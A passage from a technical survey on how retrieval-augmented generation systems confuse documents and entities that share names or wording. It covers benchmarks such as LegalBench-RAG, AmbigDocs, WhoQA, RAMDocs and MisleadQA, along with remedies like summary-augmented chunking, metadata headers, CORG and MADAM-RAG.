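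These results depended on first narrowing the search to papers with the right name. When MiniLM searched all 144,523 titles with the same detailed queries, it ranked the right paper first only 24.4% of the time. Extra words can retrieve documents that match the detail but not the name, so it seems better to find the namesakes first and then use the detail to choose among them.

The detail also has to distinguish the candidates. When exactly two papers shared a name, MiniLM chose correctly 85.9% of the time if they were on different topics and 61.0% if they were on the same one. Two papers called AutoInit both describe ways to set the starting values of a neural network, and three retrievers chose the wrong one for a query about that shared goal. Similarly, "public library" doesn't help a retriever choose between the Harrowmeres, while "Ontario" helps only if the passage mentions Ontario or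 the index has added the document's identity to the passage.

The test also made retrieval easier by taking its clues from the papers themselves. One successful query for a PRISM paper used the words "cytoplasmic", "perinuclear" and "lymphoblastic". Someone who can supply those words already knows a good deal about the paper.

#### When nobody has supplied the detail

A user who types only "Harrowmere library" may not know that there are two, so favouring the better-known place is a reasonable default. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026), which concerns searches for people by location, scores a system higher if it ranks the dominant place above an unlikely namesake.

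Defaulting to the better-known namesake can fail when the context points to a different one. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a system for sorting local news chose the most populous place with a given name. It assigned a crime in Henderson, North Carolina (population 14,000) to Henderson, Nevada (population 330,000).

Automatic query rewriting carries the same risk. If a language model guesses and expands "Harrowmere library" to "Harrowmere library Tasmania", the added detail makes the wrong page even more likely to rank first. A rewriter should take details only from the question or from evidence it has already checked. For the earlier question about the Ontario library's architect, it should keep "Ontario" in the first search.

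If no such detail exists, the system has to detect the ambiguity. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) reuses AmbER's groups for this purpose, pairing queries that give only the name "Billy Preston" with queries that specify the musician or the basketball player. A system that can distinguish the ambiguous queries from the clear ones can ask the user which person they mean.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models Żatuchin tested, asked which city the user meant in 66 of 105 requests about Ireland, 43 of 150 about Poland and none of the 195 about the Baltic cities. Many of these clarifying questions were probably unnecessary, since most people who ask about Dublin mean the Irish capital. A search agent halfway through a task may have nobody to ask. Ning and colleagues recommend that search tools show all the namesakes, which would at least let the agent compare them with the original question before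 picking one.

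## Passages taken from the wrong contract: retrieval in LegalBench-RAG

A retriever can pick the wrong document even when no two names in the collection are alike. The wording of non-disclosure agreements is so standard that one company's agreement may differ from another's only in the parties, the dates and a few terms. The parties' names usually appear at the top, and the rest of the contract tends to use "the Disclosing Party" and "the Recipient" instead.

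Suppose someone asks whether a non-disclosure agreement with a company called Evelozcity lets the other side develop similar information independently. The answer is in an exception for information that "is independently developed by or for the Recipient". That passage does not name Evelozcity or any other company, and many other agreements have a nearly identical one. In AmbER, by contrast, the famous namesake's page did contain the name in the question.

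Privacy policies pose the same problem, since much of their text is about what "we" collect. Company filings also pose this problem. Amin looked for 151 subsidiaries in the risk sections of their parent companies' filings and found only one named there.

### Measuring how often the document is wrong

Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, defined a measure for this failure, which they call document-level retrieval mismatch. It is the share of the top k passages that come from a document other than the one holding the answer:

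mismatch = (passages from other documents among the top k) / k

With k = 10, if three passages come from Evelozcity's agreement and seven from other companies' agreements, the mismatch is 7/10, or 70%.

The mismatch percentage does not measure whether the retriever found the answer. At 90%, the one passage from the right agreement might contain the exception the user needs, while at 0%, all ten passages come from the right agreement but could still miss it. Reuter and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of the retrieved text that belongs to the answer, and recall, the share of the answer's text that the retriever found, counting characters for both.

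Short documents also make some mismatch unavoidable. A 4,000-character agreement yields only eight 500-character passages. With k = 10, at least two passages must come from other documents, so the mismatch is at least 20%. With k = 64, the largest value in the study, it is at least 87.5%.

### The baseline, and a confused agreement

The questions came from LegalBench-RAG, a benchmark that tests retrieval separately from the writing of answers. It covers general contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and mobile app privacy policies.

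The standard system split documents into 500-character passages without overlap, turned them into embeddings with gte-large, and ranked them by cosine similarity. Reuter and colleagues tried other retrieval designs and embedding models, which often chose the wrong document too. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best of the four embedding models they compared. They used gte-large, the best of the open models, partly so that others could reproduce the results.

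For non-disclosure agreements, where the pool held 362 documents, over 95% of retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement. Drawing passages at random from 362 equally long documents would pick the wrong one 99.7% of the time, so the retriever did better than chance, but not by enough to be useful.

The floor for short documents may explain part of this figure at high values of k, but it cannot explain the result for the question about Evelozcity. For that question, the retriever returned the heading "NON-DISCLOSURE AGREEMENT FOR PROSPECTIVE PURCHASERS" from ROI Corporation's agreement. That heading has nothing to do with independent development. It probably ranked so high because the question also contained the words "Non-Disclosure Agreement" and the heading has little other text to dilute the match.

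### Adding a summary to every passage

The remedy that Reuter and colleagues tested, summary-augmented chunking, puts the document's identity back into each passage before indexing. It has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, writes one summary of each document in about 150 characters, covering its main entities, purpose and legal topics.
2. Software splits the document into passages.
3. The software puts the summary in front of every passage from that document.
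4. The embedding model turns each summary and passage together into a single embedding for the index.

The summary of Evelozcity's agreement named the company and described the document as a non-disclosure agreement. When this summary was added to the start of every passage, the exception about independent development ranked first.

A simplified embedding with three numbers, for independent development, Evelozcity and ROI Corporation, shows why. The question's embedding is (5, 3, 0). If both companies' agreements have the same exception, both passages are (5, 0, 0) and get a cosine score of 0.86, so the retriever has no basis for choosing between them. If the summaries add 2 for each passage's company, the passages become (5, 2, 0) and (5, 0, 2). Evelozcity's passage then scores 0.99 and ROI Corporation's scores 0.80.

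In the experiments, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch, and precision and recall both rose. The table shows the results for different passage and summary lengths, averaged over seven values of k from 1 to 64.

| Passage length (characters) | Summary length (characters) | Mismatch | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 20.70% | 10.64% | 23.43% |
| 200 | 300 | 23.49% | 8.05% | 22.91% |
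| 500 | 150 | 19.29% | 11.03% | 41.80% |
| 500 | 300 | 20.61% | 8.45% | 37.77% |
| 800 | 150 | 34.96% | 7.76% | 42.93% |
| 800 | 300 | 29.68% | 6.79% | 43.90% |

Precision is low partly because the values of k are high. At k = 64 the retriever returns up to 32,000 characters, and the answer may be a sentence or two. Mismatch jumped for passages of 800 characters, possibly because a short summary gets lost in a long passage. But a longer summary helped only at that length, and it made all three measures worse for shorter passages.

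#### More legal detail did not help

Two legal experts helped write a more demanding prompt, which told the model to pick out details that distinguish one agreement from another, such as the parties, the duration and the governing law. Lawyers would find the resulting summaries more informative, but overall retrieval was no better than with the generic ones.

The Evelozcity question suggests a reason. With the detailed summaries, the retriever found the right agreement but returned its opening paragraph, which names Evelozcity and does not answer the question. Every passage from an agreement has the same summary, so the summary cannot help the retriever choose among them. The opening paragraph names the company again in its own text, which may be why the retriever chose it. Reuter and colleagues instead suggest that either the detailed summaries suit only a narrow range of questions or a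 small embedding model cannot compress so much information into one embedding.

Keyword search involved a similar trade-off. When BM25 made up 75% of the score, the mismatch rate fell from 19.29% to 18.18% because names in the question matched names in the summaries. But recall also fell, from 41.80% to 36.56%, because a user's question and a contract clause often express the same idea in different words.

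### What a summary cannot repair

A summary helps only if the question identifies the document. If someone asks whether "the agreement" allows independent development, the retriever has nothing to match with "Evelozcity". Evelozcity's agreement also leaves the recipient's name blank, so even a perfect summary could not match it to a recipient named in the question.

Two agreements between the same companies are even harder to tell apart. If the companies signed one in 2019 and replaced it in 2023, both summaries could easily read the same, because 150 characters leave little room for detail and the generic prompt does not ask for dates. A mistake in a summary would also affect every passage of the document.

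The study also did not test whether a language model gave better answers with the improved passages. On average, about a fifth of the passages still came from the wrong document, and non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies remained the hardest. All the documents were in English, and most came from common-law countries, so the results might differ for contracts written under other legal systems.

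### Using facts the system already has

A system doesn't need a language model to write a summary if whose document it is has already been recorded. Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put a short header with fields such as company, form type, section and year in front of each passage. They used 25 annual reports from five American technology companies, whose reports repeat much of the same language from year to year.

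The table shows how often the top five passages included one from the right filing, and how often they included one that supported the answer. The figures are for general questions, such as requests for an overview of the business.

| Embedding model | Header | Right filing in top five | Supporting passage in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | No | 78.33% | 33.33% |
| text-embedding-3-small | Yes | 83.33% | 55.00% |
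| bge-m3 | No | 93.33% | 26.67% |
| bge-m3 | Yes | 96.67% | 61.67% |

Without headers, bge-m3 nearly always found the right filing but usually missed the answer. A search counts as a success in the third column if just one of its five passages comes from the right filing, so the other four could come from other companies or years, a mismatch of 80%. The header probably helped by bringing more passages from the right filing into the top five. The section name may have helped too, but company and year mattered more when Yousuf and colleagues tested the fields separately.

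Changing the question worked less well. With both embedding models, the system found no relevant passage for a larger share of questions after a language model rewrote each one to state details such as the company and year.

When headers are embedded with the text, any change to a company's details means recomputing the embeddings. Amin considers this too expensive for large organisations, whose records change often. Yousuf and colleagues offer a partial solution. They compute one embedding t for the text and another, m, for the header, scale both to length 1, and store the weighted sum αt + (1 − α)m, again scaled to length 1. If the header changes, they only need to recompute m. With α = 0.5, this did about as well as putting the header in the text. But the test was small, with 120 questions about four of the companies, and choosing among five well-known companies is much easier than choosing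 among hundreds of similar agreements.

### Paper titles and the wrong "Apollo"

Two other studies from 2026 tried adding titles. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used questions that identified each research paper only by an author's surname or by two or three words from its title. The retriever had to find the right paragraphs among about 281 papers on language processing, and most paragraphs do not repeat their paper's title.

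Putting the title in front of every paragraph raised the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten from 43.5% to 61.0%. The share of individual evidence paragraphs that the retriever found rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. (The first pair of figures is probably higher because a quarter of the 200 questions had no answer in the paper, and so perhaps no evidence to miss.)

Answers also improved. On the answerable questions, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.473 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share it declined to answer fell from 27% to 20%. Four of the five models gained about 0.10 or more. The models received the same kind of input in both versions, with each paper's title above its passages, so the gain came from better retrieval.

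GPT-5 still did better, at 0.757, when it read eleven whole papers instead of retrieved passages. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the loss of surrounding text, such as definitions. That is probably part of the reason, but the eleven papers always included the right one, while the retriever had to find it among 281. A title also doesn't directly match a question that mentions only "Smith et al.", and about half the questions used a surname. An obvious next step would be to add the authors' names to each passage.

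Shin, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *HiKEY*, describe a similar failure on questions that require several Wikipedia articles to answer. Several unrelated articles mention "Apollo", and a retriever that ranks each passage in isolation can put the wrong article first because the words match. More passages from that article then reinforce the mistake. They found this pattern by inspecting failures and did not count how often it happened, so their evidence is weaker than the before-and-after comparison with paper titles.

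The HiKEY paper does have indirect evidence. The best passage-based system found at least one of the necessary articles 97.2% of the time but all of them only 34.8% of the time. HiKEY, the paper's own system, found all of them 46.2% of the time. These figures are averages over lists of one to ten documents. Every question needs at least two articles, so a one-document list can't contain them all, and no system could reach 100% on finding all of them. Confusion over names is only one possible reason for missing an article. Another is that the question may never mention it.

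HiKEY first ranks documents by their titles and section headings, then searches for passages only within the documents it selects. Across two benchmarks, the top ten documents included 81.2% of the necessary ones when the first step used only body text, 84.6% when titles and headings were mixed into the body text, and 88.6% when they had their own field. Banerjee and colleagues mixed the title into the text, so a separate field might have improved their results further.

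This would help less with contracts. Articles that mention Apollo can be about quite different subjects, and their headings will reflect that. But two non-disclosure agreements may have exactly the same headings, leaving only the parties' names in the title to tell them apart.

### When better retrieval leaves the answers unchanged

Product manuals resemble contracts in this respect, since a manufacturer may repeat the same instructions for many models. In *CHOP* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model labels passages with the product category, one or two key nouns and the model name. If a passage seems to continue the same manual, it gets the previous passage's label. This saves work, but if the system misses where a new manual begins, it will give the second product the first one's name.

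With the labels, a correct passage ranked first 90.77% of the time, up from 81.28% for plain 500-token passages. The answers hardly changed. Their word overlap with the reference answers went from 0.2763 to 0.2760 with one retrieved passage, and from 0.4072 to 0.4080 with ten.

Word overlap is a crude measure and may have missed real improvements. The wrong manual may also have often contained the right instructions, because cleaning the filter is much the same job on two similar air conditioners. Someone cleaning a filter may not care which manual the instructions came from, but as Reuter and colleagues point out, a lawyer needs the clause from the agreement in question even when another agreement would give the same answer.

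## Merging different entities that share a name: AmbigDocs, WhoQA and RAMDocs

Some questions use a name that more than one entity shares. If someone asks only when the Harrowmere public library opened, the Tasmanian page and the Ontario page are both relevant, and neither is a wrong-entity document. The reader can still err by giving one library's date without identifying the library, or by treating both dates as facts about a single library.

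*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) measured how often language models merge different entities that share a name. One of its questions is "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?" Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Given passages about both men, Llama2-7b answered that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Chiang and Lee (2024) studied the same kind of merging in biographies.

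### How AmbigDocs works

A Wikipedia disambiguation page lists the articles that a name could refer to. Lee, Ye and Choi took names with at most ten such articles and split the articles into 100-word passages. For each name, they looked for two passages about different entities whose longest shared run of text was four to nine words. The lower limit was meant to exclude passages on unrelated topics, and the upper limit to exclude passages that were nearly identical.

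A language model then wrote a question with a different answer in each of the two passages, and another step searched the remaining passages for more answers. This produced 36,098 questions with an average of 2.92 answers each. In a manual check of 100 questions, four had a wrong answer and two had a passage that discussed more than one of the entities.

In the main test, each model got up to five gold passages in random order and was told to answer using only those passages. Every passage began with its entity's full name, so the models already had labels to help tell the entities apart.

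The answers fall into five classes, shown here with the Harrowmere libraries.

| Class | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every valid answer, each with its entity's name | The library in Harrowmere, Tasmania, opened in 1911, and the one in Ontario opened in 1934. |
| Partial | Some of the valid answers, each with its entity's name | The library in Harrowmere, Ontario, opened in 1934. |
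| Ambiguous | One valid answer without the entity's name | The Harrowmere library opened in 1911. |
| Merged | Several answers without the entities' names | The Harrowmere library opened in 1911 and 1934. |
| No answer | None of the valid answers | The passages do not say. |

The next table gives the percentage of answers in each class.

| Class | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b | Llama2-13b | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
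|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26.9 | 32.8 | 12.9 | 7.0 | 38.9 |
| Partial | 32.1 | 41.9 | 33.7 | 47.4 | 25.0 |
| Ambiguous | 15.2 | 4.4 | 22.7 | 18.9 | 12.0 |
| Merged | 21.0 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| No answer | 4.7 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

GPT-4 gave complete answers most often but merged entities as often as Llama2-7b. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's share of complete answers to 58.6% and cut its share of merged answers to 12.8%. Mistral-7b also gave complete answers more often with the examples, but its share of merged answers did not change. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models merge entities.

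The individual passages were fairly easy to read. When GPT-4 got only one gold passage, its answers contained 85.5% of the words in the correct answer on average, compared with 63.2% when it got all the gold passages together.

#### An answer can score well with the names swapped

Lee, Ye and Choi also scored each answer by how many correct facts it gave along with the right names:

entity-answer recall = (1/m) Σ R(Eᵢ, y) × R(aᵢ, y)

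m is the number of entities and y is the model's answer. R(Eᵢ, y) is the share of the distinguishing words in entity i's name that appear in y, and R(aᵢ, y) is the share of the words in entity i's correct answer that appear in y. The answer "The Harrowmere library opened in 1911 and 1934" contains both dates but neither "Tasmania" nor "Ontario", so it scores (0 × 1 + 0 × 1)/2 = 0.

Suppose the model answers that the Ontario library opened in 1911 and the Tasmanian one in 1934. Both statements are false, but every expected word is present, so the score is (1 × 1 + 1 × 1)/2 = 1. The automatic sorting into classes would also classify this answer as complete. Lee, Ye and Choi found no such swaps when they inspected 600 answers, so the problem probably had little effect on their results.

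Retrieval made the task harder. When a retriever searched Wikipedia with the ambiguous question, its top five passages included only 1.2 gold passages on average. GPT-4's entity-answer recall was 0.265 with these passages and 0.473 with gold passages alone.

### WhoQA and questions with up to eight answers

In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) built a similar test, WhoQA, from facts in Wikidata. They grouped Wikipedia entities with the same name and asked about a property they all have. For example, "What is George Washington's occupation?" has answers for the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. The test has 5,152 questions with two to eight answers each, and two annotators checked that the passages support the answers.

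Eleven models answered from one passage at a time, and then from the passages for all the namesakes together. The combined passages came first without a warning, then with a notice about the conflict and some worked examples. An answer counted as correct only if it included the facts for every entity. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | One passage | All passages, no warning | All passages, with warning |
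|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.5% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 95.5% | 9.9% | 51.9% |

Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable because a longer list gives a model more chances to miss something. But if GPT-3.5 had found each fact as reliably as it did from single passages, it would have listed all the facts for five people about 90% of the time (0.979⁵ ≈ 0.90), whereas its actual accuracy was 36.0%.

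High accuracy on WhoQA doesn't rule out merging, because the scoring doesn't require an answer to name each person. An answer that George Washington was a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist would count as correct even though it describes three men as one. Llama 3 70B scored 83.8%, so it usually mentioned everyone's occupation, but it may not always have separated the people.

A model can also score low on accuracy when it responds sensibly. For each model, Pham and colleagues reviewed up to 100 questions on which it had given none of the correct answers. GPT-3.5 had declined to answer 99% of these questions, often with an explanation that several people shared the name and a request to specify which one the user meant. Gemma declined 92%, but gave only a lack of information as the reason. Qwen1.5 72B declined only 8% and often picked one person, which is more likely to mislead someone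 who doesn't know about the others.

Pham and colleagues also conclude that models are less likely to detect a conflict when there are only a few different answers, but the evidence is mixed. Without a warning, six of the eleven models did better on questions with more than four answers, four did worse, and one did equally well.

### Four relations between documents

Search results for a shared name can also contain repetition and errors. *CORG* (Lee, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2025) classifies pairs of passages by comparing their descriptors and answers. In "The Simpsons, Season 2, contains 22 episodes", the shared name is "The Simpsons", the descriptor is "Season 2" and the answer is "22 episodes".

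They examined the top ten Bing results for AmbigDocs questions. The last column gives each relation's average share.

| Relation | Definition | Harrowmere example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracting | Both passages have descriptors, and these differ | Tasmania, 1911; Ontario, 1934 | 27.7% |
| Ambiguous | Only one passage has a descriptor | Ontario, 1934; no place given, 1911 | 25.2% |
| Counterfactual | The descriptors match but the answers differ | Ontario, 1934; Ontario, 1911 | 12.4% |
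| Duplicated | The descriptors and answers both match | Ontario, 1934; Ontario, 1934 | 34.7% |

"Distracting" has an unusual meaning here, because both passages correctly answer the ambiguous question. In tests with Llama2-7b, adding distracting passages lowered performance only slightly. Adding ambiguous or counterfactual passages lowered it more, and the model tended to give only some of the answers. A passage from the Tasmanian page that never mentions Tasmania is ambiguous in this sense.

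#### Grouping documents before answering

Different remedies worked for different types of passage. For distracting passages, making the question plural ("host countries?" instead of "host country?") raised the share of descriptor words in the answers from 52.5% to 68.9%. For ambiguous passages, replacing the unlabelled passage with a labelled version raised the share of descriptor words from 31.0% to 52.5%. For counterfactual passages, having the model read each one separately raised the share of correct answer words from 44.6% to 85.9%.

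CORG, short for Context Organizer, combines these remedies in three steps:

1. GPT-4 identifies the relations between passages. It skips some comparisons when an earlier one already settles the relation.
2. The system drops an unlabelled passage if a labelled one has the same information, and keeps one copy of each duplicate. It puts counterfactual passages in different groups, spreads the rest evenly among the groups, and makes the question plural for any group with several passages.
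3. The model answers from each group in turn, and the system combines the answers with citations.

For the Simpsons question, the result might be that Season 2 has either 18 or 22 episodes and Season 5 has 20, with a source for each figure. CORG leaves the user to decide whether 18 or 22 is correct.

Lee, Dernoncourt and colleagues tested CORG on AmbigDocs questions, adding passages written by GPT-4 so that all four relations occurred. Their main score, Disambig-F1, uses a small question-answering model to look for the fact about each named entity in the generated answer, then compares that fact's wording with the correct answer. The table gives scores out of 100.

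| Model | All passages together | Groups of similar passages | CORG | One passage at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 11.1 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| ChatGPT | 19.2 | 10.6 | 29.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 10.6 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 22.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 17.0 | 3.6 | 22.0 | 13.5 |

All eight models in the study did better with CORG than when reading all the passages together. Four of them did even better reading one passage at a time, so CORG's advantage over that simpler method is mainly efficiency. Grouping similar passages was worse than not grouping them, probably because it made the model less likely to include the descriptors that distinguish the entities.

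The efficiency comparison also understates how much computation CORG needs, because it leaves out building the graph of relations on the grounds that this happens only once per dataset. A live system would have to compare passages again for each new question. Real passages may also be harder to repair than those in the test, where every unlabelled passage had a labelled counterpart. If the only passage about the Tasmanian library doesn't mention Tasmania, CORG has nothing to replace it with.

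### RAMDocs and a debate between documents

A system that reports every answer will also repeat false ones. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) introduced RAMDocs in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* to test whether a system can keep all the valid answers while rejecting false ones.

To build RAMDocs, Wang and colleagues took 500 questions from AmbigDocs and kept one to three valid answers for each. Each answer has one to three supporting documents from a web search. For each question, they then added up to two documents in which they had replaced the correct answer with a false one, and up to two that were irrelevant or of low quality. On average, a question has 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones.

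Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate agent. All the agents are copies of the same language model.

1. Each agent reads the question and its own document, then gives an answer and an explanation.
2. Another copy of the model, the aggregator, reads these responses. It lists the answers it considers correct and explains why.
3. Each agent gets the aggregator's list and explanation, looks at its document again, and keeps or changes its answer.
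4. The process repeats until no agent changes its answer, for at most three rounds. The aggregator's last list is the final answer.

Suppose a user asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a doctored document gives 1998 for the basketball player. The aggregator should keep 1963 and 1956 because they concern different people, and reject 1998 because it conflicts with the other document about the basketball player.

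The method also protects answers that few documents support. If only one document is about the professor, the agent assigned to it reads it without several pages about the basketball player in the same prompt.

#### Gains, costs and remaining errors

The table compares MADAM-RAG with a single prompt containing all the documents, an instruction to list every correct answer, and a worked example.

| Model | AmbigDocs, one prompt | AmbigDocs, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
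|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% | 58.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2% | 52.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 63.0% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG helped every model, but less on RAMDocs, where some documents were false or irrelevant. Even the best system got about two-thirds of the RAMDocs questions wrong.

The method makes many extra calls to the model. With an average of 5.53 documents, one round takes about 6.5 calls and three rounds take almost 20. The later rounds may not be worth the extra computation. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of listed answers that were correct was 67.41% after one round, 68.52% after two and 68.57% after three. The aggregator made a bigger difference, raising a combined measure of correct and missing answers (F1) from 59.79 to 68.63 in the first round.

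Uneven evidence and false documents still caused errors. When one valid answer had a single document and the other had up to three, the one-prompt method's score fell by as much as 8%, while MADAM-RAG's changed less. False documents did much more harm, lowering the one-prompt method's score by 46% as their number rose to three, with one document for each valid answer. MADAM-RAG's score also fell but remained the highest.

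The scoring shares a weakness with WhoQA's. A response that lists only "1963" and "1956" counts as correct, even without identifying which Michael Jordan each year belongs to.

### Which university is UPRA?

One RAMDocs question is "Where is the UPRA located?" The expected answer, as reproduced in *CAGE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is Aguadilla, Puerto Rico. The supporting passage describes the University of Puerto Rico at Aguadilla. In a doctored copy of the passage, this campus is in San Juan.

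UPRA can also mean the University of Puerto Rico at Arecibo. Aguadilla and Arecibo are the only ones of the university's eleven campuses in towns that start with A. Arecibo is arguably the more natural reading, because its campus uses UPRA as its abbreviation and in its web address, while the Aguadilla campus is usually abbreviated UPRAG. The supporting passage uses "UPRAG" and never "UPRA".

Someone who knows the university well might therefore answer "Arecibo" and get no credit. RAMDocs randomly keeps only some of the valid answers to each AmbigDocs question, which may explain why Arecibo is missing.

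If MADAM-RAG gets these two passages, one agent will answer Aguadilla and the other San Juan. The aggregator has a good reason to reject the doctored passage, because a campus named after Aguadilla is unlikely to be in San Juan, even though the University of Puerto Rico has a campus there. Neither passage mentions the Arecibo campus, so more debate won't bring it up unless the model knows about it from training.

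A better response would be that the University of Puerto Rico at Aguadilla is in Aguadilla, but that UPRA may instead mean the Arecibo campus. Under the rule Wang and colleagues describe, this should still count as correct because it includes the expected answer and leaves out San Juan.

### Newer results on RAMDocs

Work from 2026 shows how hard it is to separate false documents from documents about another entity. CAGE favours passages that fit well with the others. It turns each passage into a graph of its names, numbers and relations, then ranks it by this score:

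score = 0.7 × similarity to the question + 0.3 × average similarity to the other passages

CAGE did not help on RAMDocs. The top five passages included 87.0% of the supporting ones with CAGE and 87.2% without it. That measure had little room to change, since a typical question has only five or six passages. But the share of exactly correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B also fell, by one percentage point. Qi and colleagues explain that a doctored passage has almost the same graph as the original. In the UPRA example, the two passages differ in little more than the campus's location.

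CAGE's score could also exclude a valid entity. For example, a search might return four passages about the basketball player and one about the professor, all with a similarity of 0.8 to the question. The four basketball passages have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.3 to the professor's passage. Each basketball passage scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785, while the professor's scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. The professor's passage scores lower because it differs from the majority, which is a poor reason to reject it when it is about a different person.

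With CAGE, Llama 3.3 70B answered 44.7% of RAMDocs questions exactly right, but this figure isn't comparable with MADAM-RAG's 34.4% for the same model. Qi and colleagues prompted for only a short answer, which suits questions with one answer better than those with several.

*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapted RAMDocs into a test with Chinese and English documents. Its method also extracts an answer from each document separately, and it beat single prompts on the test's original version. But simple text-matching rules got a perfect score on that version, which means the documents followed predictable templates. When the researchers made the wording more natural, their method did worse than single prompts. The method therefore depends heavily on extracting each answer reliably.

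*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) used RAMDocs to test a method for removing contradictory claims, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Locating the conflicts step by step kept more useful evidence than asking a model directly which claims to discard. However, the paper's definition of a conflict includes passages that give incompatible answers to the same question. The birth years of two different Michael Jordans could fit that definition, and removing one would delete a correct answer.

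### Listing, asking or choosing

A system has three reasonable ways to answer an ambiguous question: list every entity, ask which one the user means, or choose the most likely one.

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) favour listing all the answers when they are compatible. For example, "CI" in policing can mean "confidential informant" or "circle inspector", and they recommend giving both meanings without presenting them as a dispute. They acknowledge that other researchers would have the system ask a clarifying question, but they wanted one approach that also works for other kinds of conflict.

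Listing every answer works well when there are only a few short ones, but a complete list can include entities that the user almost certainly didn't mean. One AmbigDocs question is "What is the primary use of Lake Whitney?" The expected answers cover lakes in Connecticut and Texas, but also Lake Whitney Ranch, a property under development as a youth camp, which someone asking about a lake probably doesn't want to hear about.

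Asking the user which entity they mean becomes more attractive as the list of candidates grows. Pham and colleagues consider GPT-3.5's requests for clarification safe but not directly helpful, because the user still has to read the passages to find out who the candidates are. A question that names the candidates, such as "Do you mean the basketball player or the professor?", would avoid this and take only a moment to answer.

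Early clarification is even more valuable for multi-hop questions. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) tests questions in which each meaning of a name can lead to a separate chain of searches and set of answers. If someone asks where the architect of the Harrowmere library trained, a search agent has to research both towns' libraries and their architects to list every answer. Asking the user to specify the town before searching could halve the work.

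A system that defaults to the likeliest entity should name it in the answer. Suppose 90 out of 100 people who ask when the Harrowmere library opened mean the one in Tasmania. The answer "1911" would mislead the other ten, while "The library in Harrowmere, Tasmania, opened in 1911" would let them see that it is about the wrong town. Lee, Ye and Choi accept that when one entity is much likelier, even an answer without the name can be more useful than no answer, although their test does not count it as complete.

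Once the user has specified Ontario, the answer should not include the Tasmanian date. *MisleadQA* tests this situation by reusing AmbigDocs with unambiguous questions.

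## True statements about the wrong entity, time or place: MisleadQA

Ohio has an Adams Township in Clinton County, which had 2,091 residents at the 2010 census, and another in Coshocton County, which had 790. If someone asks for the population of the Clinton County township, a true sentence about the population of the Coshocton County one gives the wrong number.

MisleadQA, a test from October 2026, measures how often true sentences about the wrong entity, time or place lead a language model to the wrong answer. It pairs each true sentence with a false one that supports the same wrong answer, so researchers can compare the two. Wang and colleagues, who built MisleadQA, are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built RAMDocs.

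### One question and three passages

For the Clinton County question, the model must choose one of five answers: 2,036; 790; 1,110; 2,091; or "Insufficient information". It may also get one or two of these passages, shortened here.

| Passage | Text | True? | Right township? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (G) | Adams Township, Clinton County, had 2,091 residents. | Yes | Yes |
| True but out of scope (S) | Adams Township, Coshocton County, had 790 residents. | Yes | No |
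| False but in scope (F) | Adams Township, Clinton County, had 790 residents. | No | Yes |

S and F both support 790, which Wang and colleagues call the lure.

They define a scope as the set of details, such as an entity, a time and a location, that determines the answer. Let v(s) be the true answer at scope s. The question concerns a target scope s, so the correct answer is y* = v(s). A second scope, s′, differs from s in exactly one detail. The lure is the answer at that second scope, ℓ = v(s′), and it must differ from y*. Each passage pairs a scope with a value:

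G = ⟨s, y*⟩  S = ⟨s′, ℓ⟩  F = ⟨s, ℓ⟩

A passage is true if its value is the true answer at its own scope, and in scope if that scope is s.

G and S can both be true, so a careful reader can settle the question by checking the county. G and F contradict each other, and nothing in the prompt shows which is right. S and F differ in both truth and scope, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

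### The 959 questions

The questions come from FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis; SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on time or place; and AmbigDocs, the source of the namesakes.

| Source | What differs in S | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRED | Time | 200 | Nebraska's minimum wage in 1998 instead of 1997 |
| FRED | Location | 200 | Another state's minimum wage on the same date |
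| SituatedQA | Time | 183 | India's prime minister in 2002 instead of 2012 |
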